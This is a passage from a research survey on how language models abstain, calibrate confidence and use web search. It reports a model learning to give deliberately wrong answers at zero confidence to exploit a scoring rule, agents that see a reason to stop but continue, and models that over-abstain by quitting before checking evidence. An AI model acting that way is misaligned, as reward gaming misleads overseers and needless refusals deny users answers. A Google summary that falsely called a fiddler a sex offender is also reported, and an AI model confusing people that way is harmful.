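In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model trained to check answers does better than a calibrated filter. They used Qwen3-14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters, and short factual questions from the public datasets TriviaQA and NQ-Open.

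The filter scores each candidate answer by asking the original model whether the answer is true. The team calibrated this score on 500 TriviaQA questions. To build the checker, they collected four candidate answers to each of 2,000 other TriviaQA questions and trained a small add-on to the model to predict which of these 8,000 answers were correct. They calibrated it the same way. The filter and the checker scored the same answers, so any difference in their results comes from the scoring.

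Terven and colleagues also trained four variants of the answering model itself with reinforcement learning. The model wrote eight replies to each question, and training made a reply more likely if it scored above the average of the others. The variants differed in whether the team compared replies in groups of four or eight, whether the model was trained on each question at one threshold or three, and whether the reward changed with the threshold.

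At a threshold t, a correct answer earned 1 − t, a wrong one lost t, and an abstention scored 0. At 85 per cent, for example, a correct answer earned 0.15 and a wrong one lost 0.85. The table gives averages over thresholds of 65 and 85 per cent, which the team had not used in the reinforcement learning.

| Method | TriviaQA: coverage | TriviaQA: errors among answers | TriviaQA: score | NQ-Open: score |
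|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model, told the threshold | 79.4% | 42.9% | −0.141 | −0.279 |
| Filter without calibration | 71.0% | 35.7% | −0.075 | −0.229 |
| Calibrated filter | 20.2% | 23.0% | 0.024 | −0.031 |
| Trained checker | 30.9% | 14.5% | 0.042 | −0.012 |
| Reinforcement learning, groups of four, one threshold | 27.5% | 28.7% | −0.009 | −0.038 |
| Groups of eight, one threshold | 31.0% | 25.7% | −0.001 | −0.036 |
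| Groups of eight, three thresholds | 27.6% | 22.1% | 0.009 | −0.023 |
| Groups of eight, three thresholds, fixed reward | 46.3% | 31.0% | −0.027 | −0.077 |
| Always abstaining | 0% | none | 0 | 0 |

Per 100 TriviaQA questions, the untrained model gave about 45 right answers and 34 wrong ones. The calibrated filter released about 16 right and 5 wrong, and the checker about 26 right and 4 wrong. The checker removed nearly nine in ten of the wrong answers, but also roughly two in five of the right ones.

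At the 65 per cent threshold, the checker and the filter each released about 40 per cent of the answers, but 16.2 per cent of the checker's were wrong, compared with 23.0 per cent of the filter's. At 85 per cent, the filter released only 2 of 2,000 answers, because its scores almost never justified that much confidence. The checker released 20.9 per cent, and 11.3 per cent of those were wrong.

The improvement came from the checker learning to rank answers better, with an AUROC of 0.85 against 0.78 for the filter's original score. The extra 8,000 labels alone do not explain it, because the results hardly changed when the team used them to recalibrate that score.

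None of the changes to reinforcement learning produced a consistent gain. Each raised the average score, but in each case one of the three training runs lowered it. Terven and colleagues point to a possible problem with the reward. If all eight replies to a question are answers, a higher threshold subtracts the same amount from every reward. Training compares each reward with the average, which cancels that amount, so the model learns nothing about the penalty for an error. They did not test whether this explains the results, and training covered only 504 questions, so the experiment is weak evidence against reinforcement learning in general. It does suggest that a checker is a good choice when computing time is limited, since three checker runs took under 2 hours in total and the twelve reinforcement-learning runs took nearly 24.

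On NQ-Open, the checker scored better than the filter but worse than a system that always abstains. It answered only 9.5 per cent of the questions, and 43.0 per cent of those answers were marked wrong. Automatic marking inflated that error rate by rejecting correct answers that did not match the reference wording. A reviewer using ChatGPT for help checked 150 responses from both question sets and found 40 that had been wrongly marked as errors. With those corrections, the checker's NQ-Open score rose to −0.004, which is too close to zero to show that it was worse than always abstaining, though there is still no evidence that it was better.

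### A threshold with a guarantee

Conformal abstention is a way of setting the threshold that comes with a mathematical guarantee. Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention*, score an answer by how many of the model's other sampled answers agree with it. They then use n questions with known answers to find the lowest threshold at which

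(wrong answers released + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α,

where α is the error rate that the developer will tolerate. With 999 questions and a tolerance of 5 per cent, the system may release at most 49 wrong answers on the calibration set.

The added 1 allows for the next question a user asks. Suppose that question comes from the same source as the 999, so it is equally likely to be any of the 1,000. Even if the system gets it wrong, the 1,000 questions include at most 50 released errors, so the chance that the new question is one of them is at most 50 in 1,000, or 5 per cent. This limit holds however good or bad the model and its scores are, though poor scores make the system abstain more.

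The guarantee limits the share of all questions that receive a wrong answer, not the selective risk, which is the share of released answers that are wrong. In the example with 100 questions, the 75 per cent threshold produces errors on 4 per cent of questions, but 10 per cent of the released answers are wrong. A system that answered only 5 per cent of questions and got every one wrong would also meet a 5 per cent limit. The limit also holds only on average over possible calibration sets, so an unlucky set can lead to a higher error rate. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues give stricter versions that hold with high probability.

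Later methods aim to control the error rate among the answers a model gives, which a reader would care about more. *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) describes COIN, which limits this rate with high probability. *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (2026) offers bounds on how often the model answers and on how often those answers are right. With its method, 75.0 per cent of the answers given were right on average over six question sets. That was the best result in its comparison, but an error rate of one in four may be too high to be useful even when the guarantee holds.

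The guarantee depends on new questions resembling the calibration questions. Suppose a developer calibrates on chart hits, and the system answers half the questions and gets 6 per cent of those answers wrong, so that errors affect 3 per cent of all questions. If users ask about obscure singles instead, the same level of agreement may mean that 40 per cent of the answers are wrong. If the system still answers half the questions, errors then affect 20 per cent of them. The proof no longer applies, because it assumes that any new question could equally well have been one of the calibration questions. Even if the mix of questions stays the same, the guarantee covers only the average error rate. If nine in ten questions are about hits, with errors on 2 per cent of them, the system can make errors on 30 per cent of the questions about obscure singles and still stay below 5 per cent overall.

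Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, measured this kind of failure with ordinary calibration in 12 versions of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. A filter calibrated on TriviaQA and applied to PopQA, which includes many obscure entities, released 29 per cent of the answers at a threshold of 75 per cent and scored worse than always abstaining. Calibration on PopQA made the filter too cautious on TriviaQA, which is the safer mistake. A developer who expects questions about obscure records should therefore calibrate on obscure records. This may not take many examples. In Moon's test of OLMo 3 7B, a filter calibrated on 100 labelled questions scored worse than always abstaining at the 75 per cent threshold, but one calibrated on 200 scored better.

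### Asking the model to answer only if it is sure

Users usually can't install a filter, but they can add an instruction to their prompt. Zong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *I-CALM*, compared a plain request to say "I don't know" when uncertain with their longer I-CALM prompt. In the longer prompt, they asked the model to state its confidence and told it that it would get 1 point for a correct answer, minus 1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for abstaining. They also listed principles such as telling the truth and making no assumptions without evidence. After each abstention, they made the model guess so they could count the correct answers it had withheld. The table gives results on PopQA.

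| Model | Instruction | Coverage | Errors among answers | Correct answers kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | None | 97% | 53.3% | 99.4% |
| GPT-5 mini | "I don't know" if uncertain | 29.0% | 22.0% | 46.8% |
| GPT-5 mini | I-CALM | 56.4% | 35.5% | 80.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | None | 99.9% | 44.4% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | "I don't know" if uncertain | 70.4% | 32.5% | 83.6% |
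| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | I-CALM | 70.6% | 32.2% | 87.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | None | 96.3% | 68.3% | 99.7% |
| Llama 3 8B | "I don't know" if uncertain | 0.2% | 12.1% | 0.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | I-CALM | 44.7% | 51.5% | 80.5% |

The plain instruction made Llama 3 8B abstain on almost every question, while Gemini answered 70 per cent of them. With I-CALM, by contrast, every model kept at least four-fifths of its correct answers. I-CALM also reduced errors more on rare facts than on popular ones.

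Whether I-CALM is better than the plain instruction for GPT-5 mini depends on the penalty for an error. With a 1-point penalty, the model scores about 16 points per 100 questions under either prompt. With a 3-point penalty, it scores about 3 under the plain instruction and about -24 under I-CALM.

With the same number of answers released, a simple threshold on the model's stated confidence left slightly fewer errors than I-CALM for GPT-5 mini (32.3 per cent), about as many for Gemini (33.0) and more for Llama (57.1).

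The models did not maximize their expected points. Under I-CALM's payoffs, answering beats abstaining only when the chance of being right is above 70 per cent, so a model that followed them perfectly would have an error rate below 30 per cent. All three models exceeded that rate. In a separate test of extreme payoffs, Zong and colleagues raised the penalty for a wrong answer from 1 point to 100, which should make a model answer only when it is over 99 per cent sure. GPT-5 mini's error rate went from 41.8 to 42.5 per cent. When they instead offered 40 points for abstaining, forty times the reward for a correct answer, the error rate fell to 28.5 per cent. A model maximizing its points would never have answered under that payoff, but GPT-5 mini still answered about two-thirds of the questions it could get right.

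Moon found the same insensitivity in the small open models. When the prompt included a line telling them to reply only with an answer or with "I abstain", raising the stated threshold from 50 to 90 per cent changed the average abstention rate by less than 1 point. Adding that line raised the rate from 20 to 91 per cent at a threshold of 75 per cent. Without it, the rate at the same threshold ranged from 10 to 35 per cent, depending on how the rule was worded. The frontier models that Kalai and colleagues tested abstained more as the threshold rose, though not enough. Ability may explain part of the difference, but the evidence on stronger models is mixed. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) raised the stated penalty as high as 100 for ten models, including Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5-mini, and abstention hardly changed.

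Applying the threshold outside the model is more reliable than stating it in the prompt. When the same team released answers only if the model's stated confidence exceeded L/(1 + L), where L is the penalty for a wrong answer, all ten models scored better on Humanity's Last Exam at penalties of 10 and above. GPT-5-mini improved from −0.54 to −0.09. But every score stayed below zero. A calibrated model would score zero or higher, so the models' stated confidence must have been too high.

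### The year instead of the date

A system that doubts an exact answer can give a less specific one. If a model's guesses at a singer's date of birth are spread over many days but nearly all fall in 1951, "1951" is a safer answer than any one date and more useful than "I don't know". If the guesses also vary in year, "the early 1950s" may still be right.

Ellinger and Groh (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence*, put a value on such answers by measuring how far they narrow down a period of 1,000 years. For an answer that covers w years, the value is

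ln(1000/w) / ln(1000 × 365).

A correct answer scores 1 if it gives the exact day, 0.54 if it gives the year, 0.36 for the decade and 0.18 for the century. A wrong answer scores −1 however vague it is, and an abstention scores 0. Suppose the model is 60 per cent sure of the day, 95 per cent sure of the year and 99 per cent sure of the decade. On average, giving the day scores 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.20, giving the year scores 0.95 × 0.54 − 0.05 = 0.46, and giving the decade scores 0.35. The year is the best answer, although the model is more certain of the decade.

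To teach models this behaviour, Ellinger and Groh sampled 20 answers to each question about the births and deaths of well-known people. They took the most precise value that at least 16 answers supported and fine-tuned the model to give that value directly. When no value had enough support, they trained it to say it did not know. The table shows results on dates for people outside the training set, with scores multiplied by 100.

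| Method | Qwen3.5-9B: correct | Qwen3.5-9B: score | Gemma 4 31B: correct | Gemma 4 31B: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer | 61.0% | 20.0 | 50.0% | −2.6 |
| Prompt asking for the most precise reliable answer | 62.3% | 21.6 | 56.9% | 7.4 |
| Never more precise than the year | 84.0% | 29.3 | 83.3% | 29.9 |
| Combining 20 sampled answers | 71.4% | 36.1 | 62.9% | 20.0 |
| Fine-tuning | 70.1% | 37.5 | 62.6% | 15.5 |

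Cutting every date down to the year made many wrong answers right, because the year was often correct and only the rest of the date was wrong. Fine-tuning gave Qwen the best score because it kept exact dates that Qwen got right. For Gemma, cutting dates to the year worked better, though Ellinger and Groh chose that cut-off after seeing the test results, which favours the rule a little. Fine-tuning also made Gemma somewhat less cautious on kinds of fact that were not in the training set. The researchers preferred the original model's reply in 1,103 comparisons, and in 916 of these the fine-tuned model had replaced an abstention with a wrong answer.

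Dates and places suit this approach because they form hierarchies. A record label is harder to generalize. "A small British label" might be a correct answer to the question about "Tin Harbour Lights", but it would not help someone trying to license the recording.

### How people respond to doubt

A hedge such as "probably Pellwick Records" keeps the precise answer and adds a warning. In the example with 100 questions, a system could state the 40 most confident answers plainly, hedge the 30 that are 60 per cent accurate and withhold the rest. Readers would see 4 errors stated as fact and 12 marked as doubtful, and would lose 6 correct answers instead of the 24 they would lose if the hedged answers were also withheld. The benefit depends on what readers do with the warning.

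People seem to understand expressions of uncertainty roughly as intended. In *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans* (2024), 94 people converted 14 such expressions into probabilities, and on average they gave higher numbers to more confident wording. A model's certainty also slightly influences how sure people feel about their own decisions. In an experiment in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants' confidence averaged about 5.9 out of 7 when the system's certainty was high and 5.6 when it was low.

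It is less clear that hedges help people tell right answers from wrong ones. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes earlier work in which hedging made users less confident and less likely to accept answers, but no more accurate. That would happen if users discounted every hedged answer without checking it, or if hedged answers were no more likely to be wrong than unhedged ones.

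In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) showed each of 599 people in the United States 18 questions with prepared replies. Participants rated false answers as less accurate than true ones but more satisfying than refusals. On a scale of 1 to 5, an unexplained refusal scored about 1.2. Adding a reason, such as conflicting information, raised the score to 1.9 when 2 of the 18 replies were refusals, but made no clear difference when 4 were. Participants who saw no refusals gave an average rating of 3.38, although half their answers were false, compared with 3.21 for those who saw two explained refusals.

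Nahar and colleagues found no sign that occasional refusals made a system's other answers seem more accurate. But they had assigned refusals without regard to which answers would have been wrong, so the remaining answers were in fact no more accurate, and half were false in every group. A system that withheld mainly its errors might earn more trust over time. The participants also had no stake in the questions, and someone relying on an answer to decide which record label to pay for a licence would probably mind a false one more.

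## Can models be trained to say "I don't know" at the right times?

Training can teach a model to abstain on many questions it would otherwise get wrong, and in the best experiments the model loses few correct answers. Most of these results come from models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The outcome depends heavily on what the training rewards, and a poor choice can make a model decline questions it could have answered. Some of the newest commercial models abstain far more often than their predecessors, sometimes before checking the evidence.

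### Relabelling the questions a model fails

The simplest approach changes the example replies in supervised fine-tuning. In *R-Tuning*, Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) ran a model once over the training questions. They added "I am sure" to the examples it got right and "I am unsure" to those it got wrong, then fine-tuned the model on both groups. If the model had wrongly named Corran Records as the label of "Tin Harbour Lights", the new example would read "Pellwick Records. I am unsure." Because the example keeps the correct answer, the model may still learn facts it did not know, which Gekhman and colleagues found harmful. A variant replaces the answer with the expression of uncertainty.

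The team trained three early open models, with 3 to 13 billion parameters, on half the subject areas in a question set and tested them on both halves. They measured average precision, which is high when a model is more confident in its correct answers than in its wrong ones. On ParaRel, a set of factual questions, the method raised average precision by less than half a point in the subject areas used for training. In the other areas, the largest model scored 77.3 with the method and 64.1 with ordinary fine-tuning, but the middle-sized model scored lower with the method (74.6 against 78.1).

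The trained models also refused 87 to 99 per cent of questions that had no valid answer, such as questions about made-up concepts. With ordinary fine-tuning, the same models refused at most 35 per cent. However, a model that refused everything would score 100 per cent on this test.

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, later showed that such training can generalize badly. In their version of R-Tuning, they changed the training answer to a question to "I don't know" if none of 256 sampled answers was right. Before this training on factual questions, the model solved 83.0 per cent of a set of school mathematics problems. Afterwards, it solved 2.4 per cent and abstained on 91.3 per cent. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same factual questions also reduced the share solved, to 16.3 per cent, so the new labels were not the only cause.

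### What should an abstention earn?

Reinforcement learning needs no labels for what the model knows. In TruthRL, Wei and colleagues' own method, a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −1. The model writes several replies to each question, and training makes a reply more or less likely according to its advantage:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group.

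Suppose the model writes two replies to the question about "Tin Harbour Lights", "I don't know" and "Corran Records". If every reply except a correct answer earned −1, both would match the group average and the model would learn nothing from them. With a reward of 0 for abstaining, the average is −0.5, so the abstention gets an advantage of 1 and the wrong answer −1. If two more replies correctly name Pellwick, the average rises to 0.25, and training makes the abstention slightly less likely. The same reward can therefore encourage abstention on one question and discourage it on another, and its effect changes as the model learns.

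The reward for abstaining, r, also sets the point at which guessing stops being worthwhile. If an answer has probability p of being right, it earns p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 on average. Answering beats abstaining when 2p − 1 > r, which means

p > (1 + r)/2.

Wei and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B with three values of r and tested it with supplied documents on CRAG, a set of factual questions. The shares of correct answers below are calculated from their other figures.

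| Reward for abstaining (r) | Answering pays above | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

Raising the reward for abstaining from −0.5 to 0 removed about seven wrong answers for each correct one lost. Raising it again removed 3.6 wrong answers per 100 questions but lost 6.1 correct ones. Wei and colleagues recommend a reward of 0 because it gave the best net score, but that score also counts an abstention as 0. If an abstention were worth half a point to the user, the model trained with a reward of 0.5 would score higher, about 52 points to 49. A developer therefore has to decide before training how serious an error is.

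### Fewer errors with few correct answers lost

In their main experiments, Wei and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on CRAG alone and tested them on CRAG and three other question sets. The table gives averages over all four sets when the models answered from memory. The remaining replies were abstentions.

| Method | Llama: correct | Llama: wrong | Qwen: correct | Qwen: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
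| Prompt only | 32.1% | 53.1% | 22.7% | 61.4% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 24.8% | 75.2% | 21.3% | 78.7% |
| R-Tuning | 19.9% | 33.5% | 9.8% | 11.3% |
| Reinforcement learning, no credit for abstaining | 36.7% | 63.3% | 28.6% | 70.6% |
| TruthRL | 31.0% | 20.5% | 18.6% | 12.9% |

For Llama, TruthRL removed more than 60% of the wrong answers and lost about 1 correct answer per 100 questions, while R-Tuning lost 12. Reinforcement learning that gave no credit for abstaining produced the most correct answers, but the models almost stopped abstaining.

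The improvement carried over to questions from other sources. On Natural Questions, which was not in the training data, Llama's wrong answers fell from 49.2 to 30.9 per cent and its correct answers stayed at about 44 per cent. The results were less impressive on MuSiQue, where a model has to combine several facts. TruthRL cut Llama's errors there from 64.7 to 16.0 per cent, but the trained model answered only 8.2 per cent of the questions correctly, so it would have scored better by always abstaining. Averaged over the four sets, about 40 per cent of the answers the trained model gave were still wrong, down from 62 per cent before training.

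These scores do not separate famous entities from obscure ones. The nearest evidence is a group of CRAG questions that almost no method answered correctly. With documents supplied, the TruthRL version of Llama abstained on 84.5 per cent of them and got the rest wrong, while some other methods were wrong nearly every time. But questions can be difficult for reasons other than an obscure name, so this does not show how the model would handle a record known from a few web pages.

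Wei and colleagues also tried labeling questions beyond the model's knowledge and giving 1 point for abstaining on them. This slightly lowered the average net score, from 25.6 to 23.2. They suggest that the labels went out of date because training changed what the model knew. The basic reward does not guarantee success either, since Terven and colleagues found no consistent gain from varying a similar reward in a much smaller experiment.

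### Rewarding accurate confidence

A model trained with a fixed reward for abstaining learns a single threshold, but a lawyer and a music fan may want different ones. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, instead train a model to give an answer together with its confidence, q. Their method, RLCR, uses the reward

R = c − (q − c)²,

where c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The squared term is the Brier score, which is a proper scoring rule, meaning that a model gets its best average score by stating its true chance of being right.

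Suppose an answer has a 60 per cent chance of being right. If the model states 60 per cent, it scores 0.84 when right and −0.36 when wrong, or 0.36 on average. If it states 100 per cent, it scores 1 when right and −1 when wrong, or only 0.20 on average. In general, a model that states its true chance p of being right scores p² on average. Because p² rises with p, the model also gets its best average score by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

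The point for correctness is essential because a model trained on the Brier score alone could give a nonsensical answer, state 0 per cent confidence and lose nothing. When Damani and colleagues trained a model this way, its accuracy fell to zero.

With some proper scoring rules, this combination can give a deliberately wrong answer a higher score than an honest one. Under the logarithmic rule, a model with a 50 per cent chance of being right would score 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average for an honest reply, and 0 for a deliberately wrong answer with no confidence. A model trained on a simple prediction task learned to give such wrong answers. This did not happen on ordinary factual questions, where accuracy under the same rule was only slightly lower than with the Brier score.

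Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, each with several paragraphs of text. In two-thirds of the examples they removed one or both of the paragraphs needed for the answer, so the model often lacked the information it needed. They trained a comparison model in the same way but rewarded it only for correct answers. Each cell below gives the comparison model's figure first and RLCR's second.

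| Test | Correct | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 63.0% → 62.1% | 0.37 → 0.03 | 0.50 → 0.69 |
| TriviaQA | 62.2% → 60.8% | 0.38 → 0.06 | 0.50 → 0.73 |
| SimpleQA | 12.4% → 12.1% | 0.88 → 0.34 | 0.50 → 0.60 |

The comparison model stated nearly full confidence in almost every answer, so its confidence scores were useless for finding errors. Training with RLCR made the scores informative on TriviaQA, which was not part of the training. The improvement was much smaller on SimpleQA, the closest of these tests to questions about obscure entities. There, the RLCR model was still far too confident, and its scores separated right answers from wrong ones only slightly better than chance.

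One SimpleQA question asks who received the Oceanography Society's Jerlov Award in 2018 (Annick Bricaud). The comparison model named Laurence C. Smith with 100 per cent confidence, while the RLCR model named "Dr. David W. Schiedek" with 25 per cent. Both answers are wrong, but a system that withholds answers below 50 per cent confidence would withhold the second.

Damani and colleagues also trained a model with 1 point for a correct answer, half a point for abstaining and nothing for an error. This reward sets the same 50 per cent threshold for answering as TruthRL. When they made that model answer every question and state its confidence, its calibration error on HotpotQA was 0.31, ten times that of RLCR. The comparison is somewhat unfair because they had not trained the model to state its confidence, but it illustrates how little a reward for abstaining teaches a model about degrees of confidence.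 They also warn that a model that learns to abstain may stop attempting hard questions and miss the chance to learn the answers.

### Questions that nobody could answer

In some cases "I don't know" is the right answer whatever the model has learned. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) combines 20 sets of questions, including more than 35,000 questions that have no definite answer. Some rest on false premises, depend on personal opinion or concern events after the model's training. Others lack necessary information, as when an owner asks how much medicine to give a dog but doesn't state its weight. The main measure is the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstains, and a reply that points out the problem with the question counts as abstaining.

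None of the 20 models did well throughout, and larger ones were hardly better. Most surprisingly, Kirichenko and colleagues found that two models trained to reason at length, DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B and s1.1 32B, abstained 24 per cent less on average than the models they were built from. Abstention fell even on mathematics and science questions, where such training improves accuracy most. When a problem lacked a necessary fact, the reasoning models often invented one.

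As the team let s1.1 reason for longer, it solved more of the answerable problems but abstained no more often, and on one set of mathematics problems it abstained less. The results for OpenAI's o1 were mixed.

The reward used in training is a likely cause. Tülu 3 is a family of models whose developers published the version from each training stage. Abstention mostly improved when the models learned from example replies and human preferences, then fell after reinforcement learning that rewarded verifiably correct results. This agrees with TruthRL's finding that models stop abstaining when abstentions earn no credit, and suggests that the problem lies in how developers train reasoning rather than in reasoning itself.

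*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models often expressed doubt while working through a problem but still gave a definite answer, and that their internal states reflect whether the problem is solvable. Newer models also sometimes identify a problem without acting on it. *AgentAbstain* (2026) tested 15 models on tasks in which a reason to stop emerged during the work. Claude Opus 4.7 identified the reason but continued in 17.5 per cent of runs, and Kimi K2.5 did so in 34.0 per cent.

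AbstentionBench's models date from 2024 and early 2025, and some current ones are much better at detecting missing evidence. *EarthRecord* (2026) asks models about satellite images and lets them reply that the evidence is insufficient. GPT-6 Astra did so in all 36 runs where that was the right reply, Claude Opus 5.5 in 35, and Gemini 3 Flash in only 5. These results don't guarantee good judgment about obscure records because, as Wagner found, a model can detect that a question is unanswerable and still fail to detect that it lacks the answer to an ordinary one.

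### Models that decline too much

*EarthRecord* also includes answerable questions, so it can detect over-abstention. Its "recognition" questions require a model to identify something, usually from images, and its "computable" questions have answers that the model can calculate. The table gives the share of runs in which each model replied that the evidence was insufficient.

| Model | Evidence really insufficient | Recognition | Computable |
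|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 97% | 4.2% | 0.0% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 97% | 4.6% | 0.0% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 100% | 29.7% | 0.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 38.8% | 0.7% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 92% | 40.2% | 41.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 14% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol abstained almost every time they should have and rarely otherwise, so a model can be cautious without abstaining too often. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol usually gave up on recognition questions after two or three steps, mostly without opening an image, but typically took five to ten steps when they answered. This suggests that they abstained more because they stopped looking early than because the evidence was missing.

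Mistaken abstentions are harder to identify when models answer from memory. Wilcox, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*, gave eight models 194 multiple-choice questions drawn from Arctic research. Each question had four possible answers and an option to abstain. In one version, one of the four answers was correct, and in the second, a false answer replaced it. The team counts every abstention in the first version as over-abstention. The shares of right and wrong answers below are approximations calculated from the paper's other scores.

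| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Abstained after removal of the correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5.6 Sol | 58% | 42% | 0.2% | 2.1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 56% | 38% | 6.4% | 10.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 45% | 19% | 36.1% | 46.9% |
| ChatGPT Astra | 34% | 3% | 63.0% | 74.1% |

ChatGPT Astra, presumably GPT-6 Astra, looks extremely over-cautious by the team's definition, but fewer than one in ten of its answers were wrong, compared with about two in five for ChatGPT 5.6 Sol. With a penalty of 1 point per error, Astra would score about 31 points per 100 questions and Sol about 15. Many of Astra's abstentions probably replaced errors, but the team did not make it guess, so we can't tell how many replaced correct answers.

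The last column shows a weaker result. When the correct option was removed, Astra abstained only 11 points more often, so it chose a false answer about a quarter of the time. On topics where it has high confidence, it may pick the most plausible option without checking whether that option is true.

A language model wrote the questions from published papers, no expert reviewed the questions, and the models had to answer them without consulting the papers. The results may therefore not apply to other subjects.

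Models also abstain when the supplied documents contain enough information to answer. In *LIT-RAGBench* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4 abstained on 25.9 per cent of such tasks and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 4.6 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4 also detected every contradiction between documents in the test, including ones that many other models missed. The same caution could explain both its high abstention rate and its success at detecting contradictions.

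Nguyen and colleagues reduced mistaken abstentions without retraining the whole model by using a small network that reads the components behind the decision to answer.

### Changes in commercial models

According to Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.1, the report on the model's tests, Mythos 5.1 abstains less often than the older Mythos 5 on factual questions answered from memory. It gives more correct answers and more wrong ones, and its net score is slightly lower. If that score is correct answers minus wrong ones, slightly more than half of the additional answers were wrong.

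Anthropic also describes hallucination in Claude Sonnet 5 as "markedly improved" over Sonnet 4.6. Such a claim is hard to interpret without counts of correct answers and abstentions.

OpenAI's models show a clearer change. GPT-6 Astra guesses much less than GPT-5.6 Sol on AA-Omniscience, although it is only modestly more accurate, and the difference is even larger in the Arctic test. More knowledge can hardly explain a rise in abstention from 0.2 to 63 per cent. A change in training is more likely, but the scores do not show what it was. A reward like TruthRL's, different example replies or a separate answer checker could each produce this pattern. The cause of the very low hallucination rate of Google's Gemini 4 Argon is uncertain for the same reason.

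## Do web search and citations make answers more reliable?

Web search makes models much more accurate on short factual questions when it finds a page about the right entity. Citations help less directly, by giving the reader a page to check, but that page may not support the answer.

Search products usually blur the distinction between retrieval, citation, and citation checking. Retrieval gives the model documents to work from. A request for citations makes it attach links or references to its statements. A citation check, which is usually left to the reader, compares each statement with the page it cites. A system can have one of these without the others. For example, a model can use a retrieved page without linking to it, or attach references from memory without searching.

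### From a question to a cited answer

Suppose someone asks a chatbot with web search which label first issued "Tin Harbour Lights". The model writes a query, a search engine returns a list of pages, and the system adds text from a few of them to the model's input. The model then writes an answer with a link. This process can go wrong in at least four ways.

| Failure | What happens | Would a citation check catch it? |
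|---|---|---|
| No useful page | The search finds only pages about the duo's tours. The model names Corran Records from memory and links to one of them | Yes, because the page names no label |
| Namesake | The search finds another record with the same title, and the model gives that record's label | Only if the checker notices that it is a different record |
| Wrong page | A fan page credits the single to Corran, and the model repeats the error | No, because the page supports the answer |
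| Added detail | A discography names Pellwick, and the model adds that the label was based in Hull | Yes, because the discography gives no location |

All four answers would look equally well sourced. In the first and last, the model was at fault because it stated more than its page supported. In the other two, it reported what the page said, and to avoid the error it would have to check whether the page was reliable or look for a second one.

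### Another person with the same name

An AI search summary can do real damage when it confuses someone with a namesake. In December 2025, Google's AI summary about the fiddler Ashley MacIsaac falsely listed convictions for sexual assault, internet luring, assaulting a woman and attempting to assault a minor (The Canadian Press, *AI-generated content wrongly accuses fiddler Ashley MacIsaac of being sex offender*, 2025). Godin reports in *AI misinformation leads to 'mistaken identity,' concert cancellation* that the information was about another person, from Newfoundland.

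MacIsaac learned of the summary when the Sipekne'katik First Nation confronted him with it and cancelled his 19 December concert. He also feared for his safety, according to The Globe and Mail's *Fiddler Ashley MacIsaac has show cancelled over Google AI-generated misinformation* (2025). The First Nation later apologised publicly, the Canadian broadcaster CKOM reported in its coverage of the lawsuit he then brought.

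A conventional list of search results would have shown articles about the other man as separate items, and a reader could have seen from a photograph or home town that they were about someone else. A summary that combines facts from several pages under one name removes those clues. A link would help only a reader who opened it and compared the details.

### When the page itself is wrong

Models don't always repeat the false claims they find. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) describes a test that NPR ran with NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, using false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. Popular chatbots mostly debunked the stories and were less likely than search engines to pass them on uncritically. The AI summaries that appear above search results did worse.

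A false page is probably easier to debunk when other pages contradict it. If only a fan page mentions who issued an obscure single, the search will find no page that contradicts it.

Chatbots also sometimes cite state-controlled foreign outlets, which many readers would not choose as sources. In tests by Forum AI, a company that evaluates chatbots on news, about 15 per cent of responses cited at least one such outlet (Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench*). On foreign policy the share was 35 per cent overall, 51 per cent for ChatGPT and 44 per cent for Grok. These citations can be appropriate when a question concerns a government's own position, but Forum AI found that this was not always the reason for them.

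### How much does search help?

In early experiments, retrieved documents helped most with questions about obscure entities. Mallen and colleagues tested retrieval on PopQA in 2022 and found that it could cause wrong answers about famous entities to questions the model answered correctly without it. They therefore retrieved documents only when an entity's popularity fell below a threshold, which was more accurate than retrieving for every question and cost less to run.

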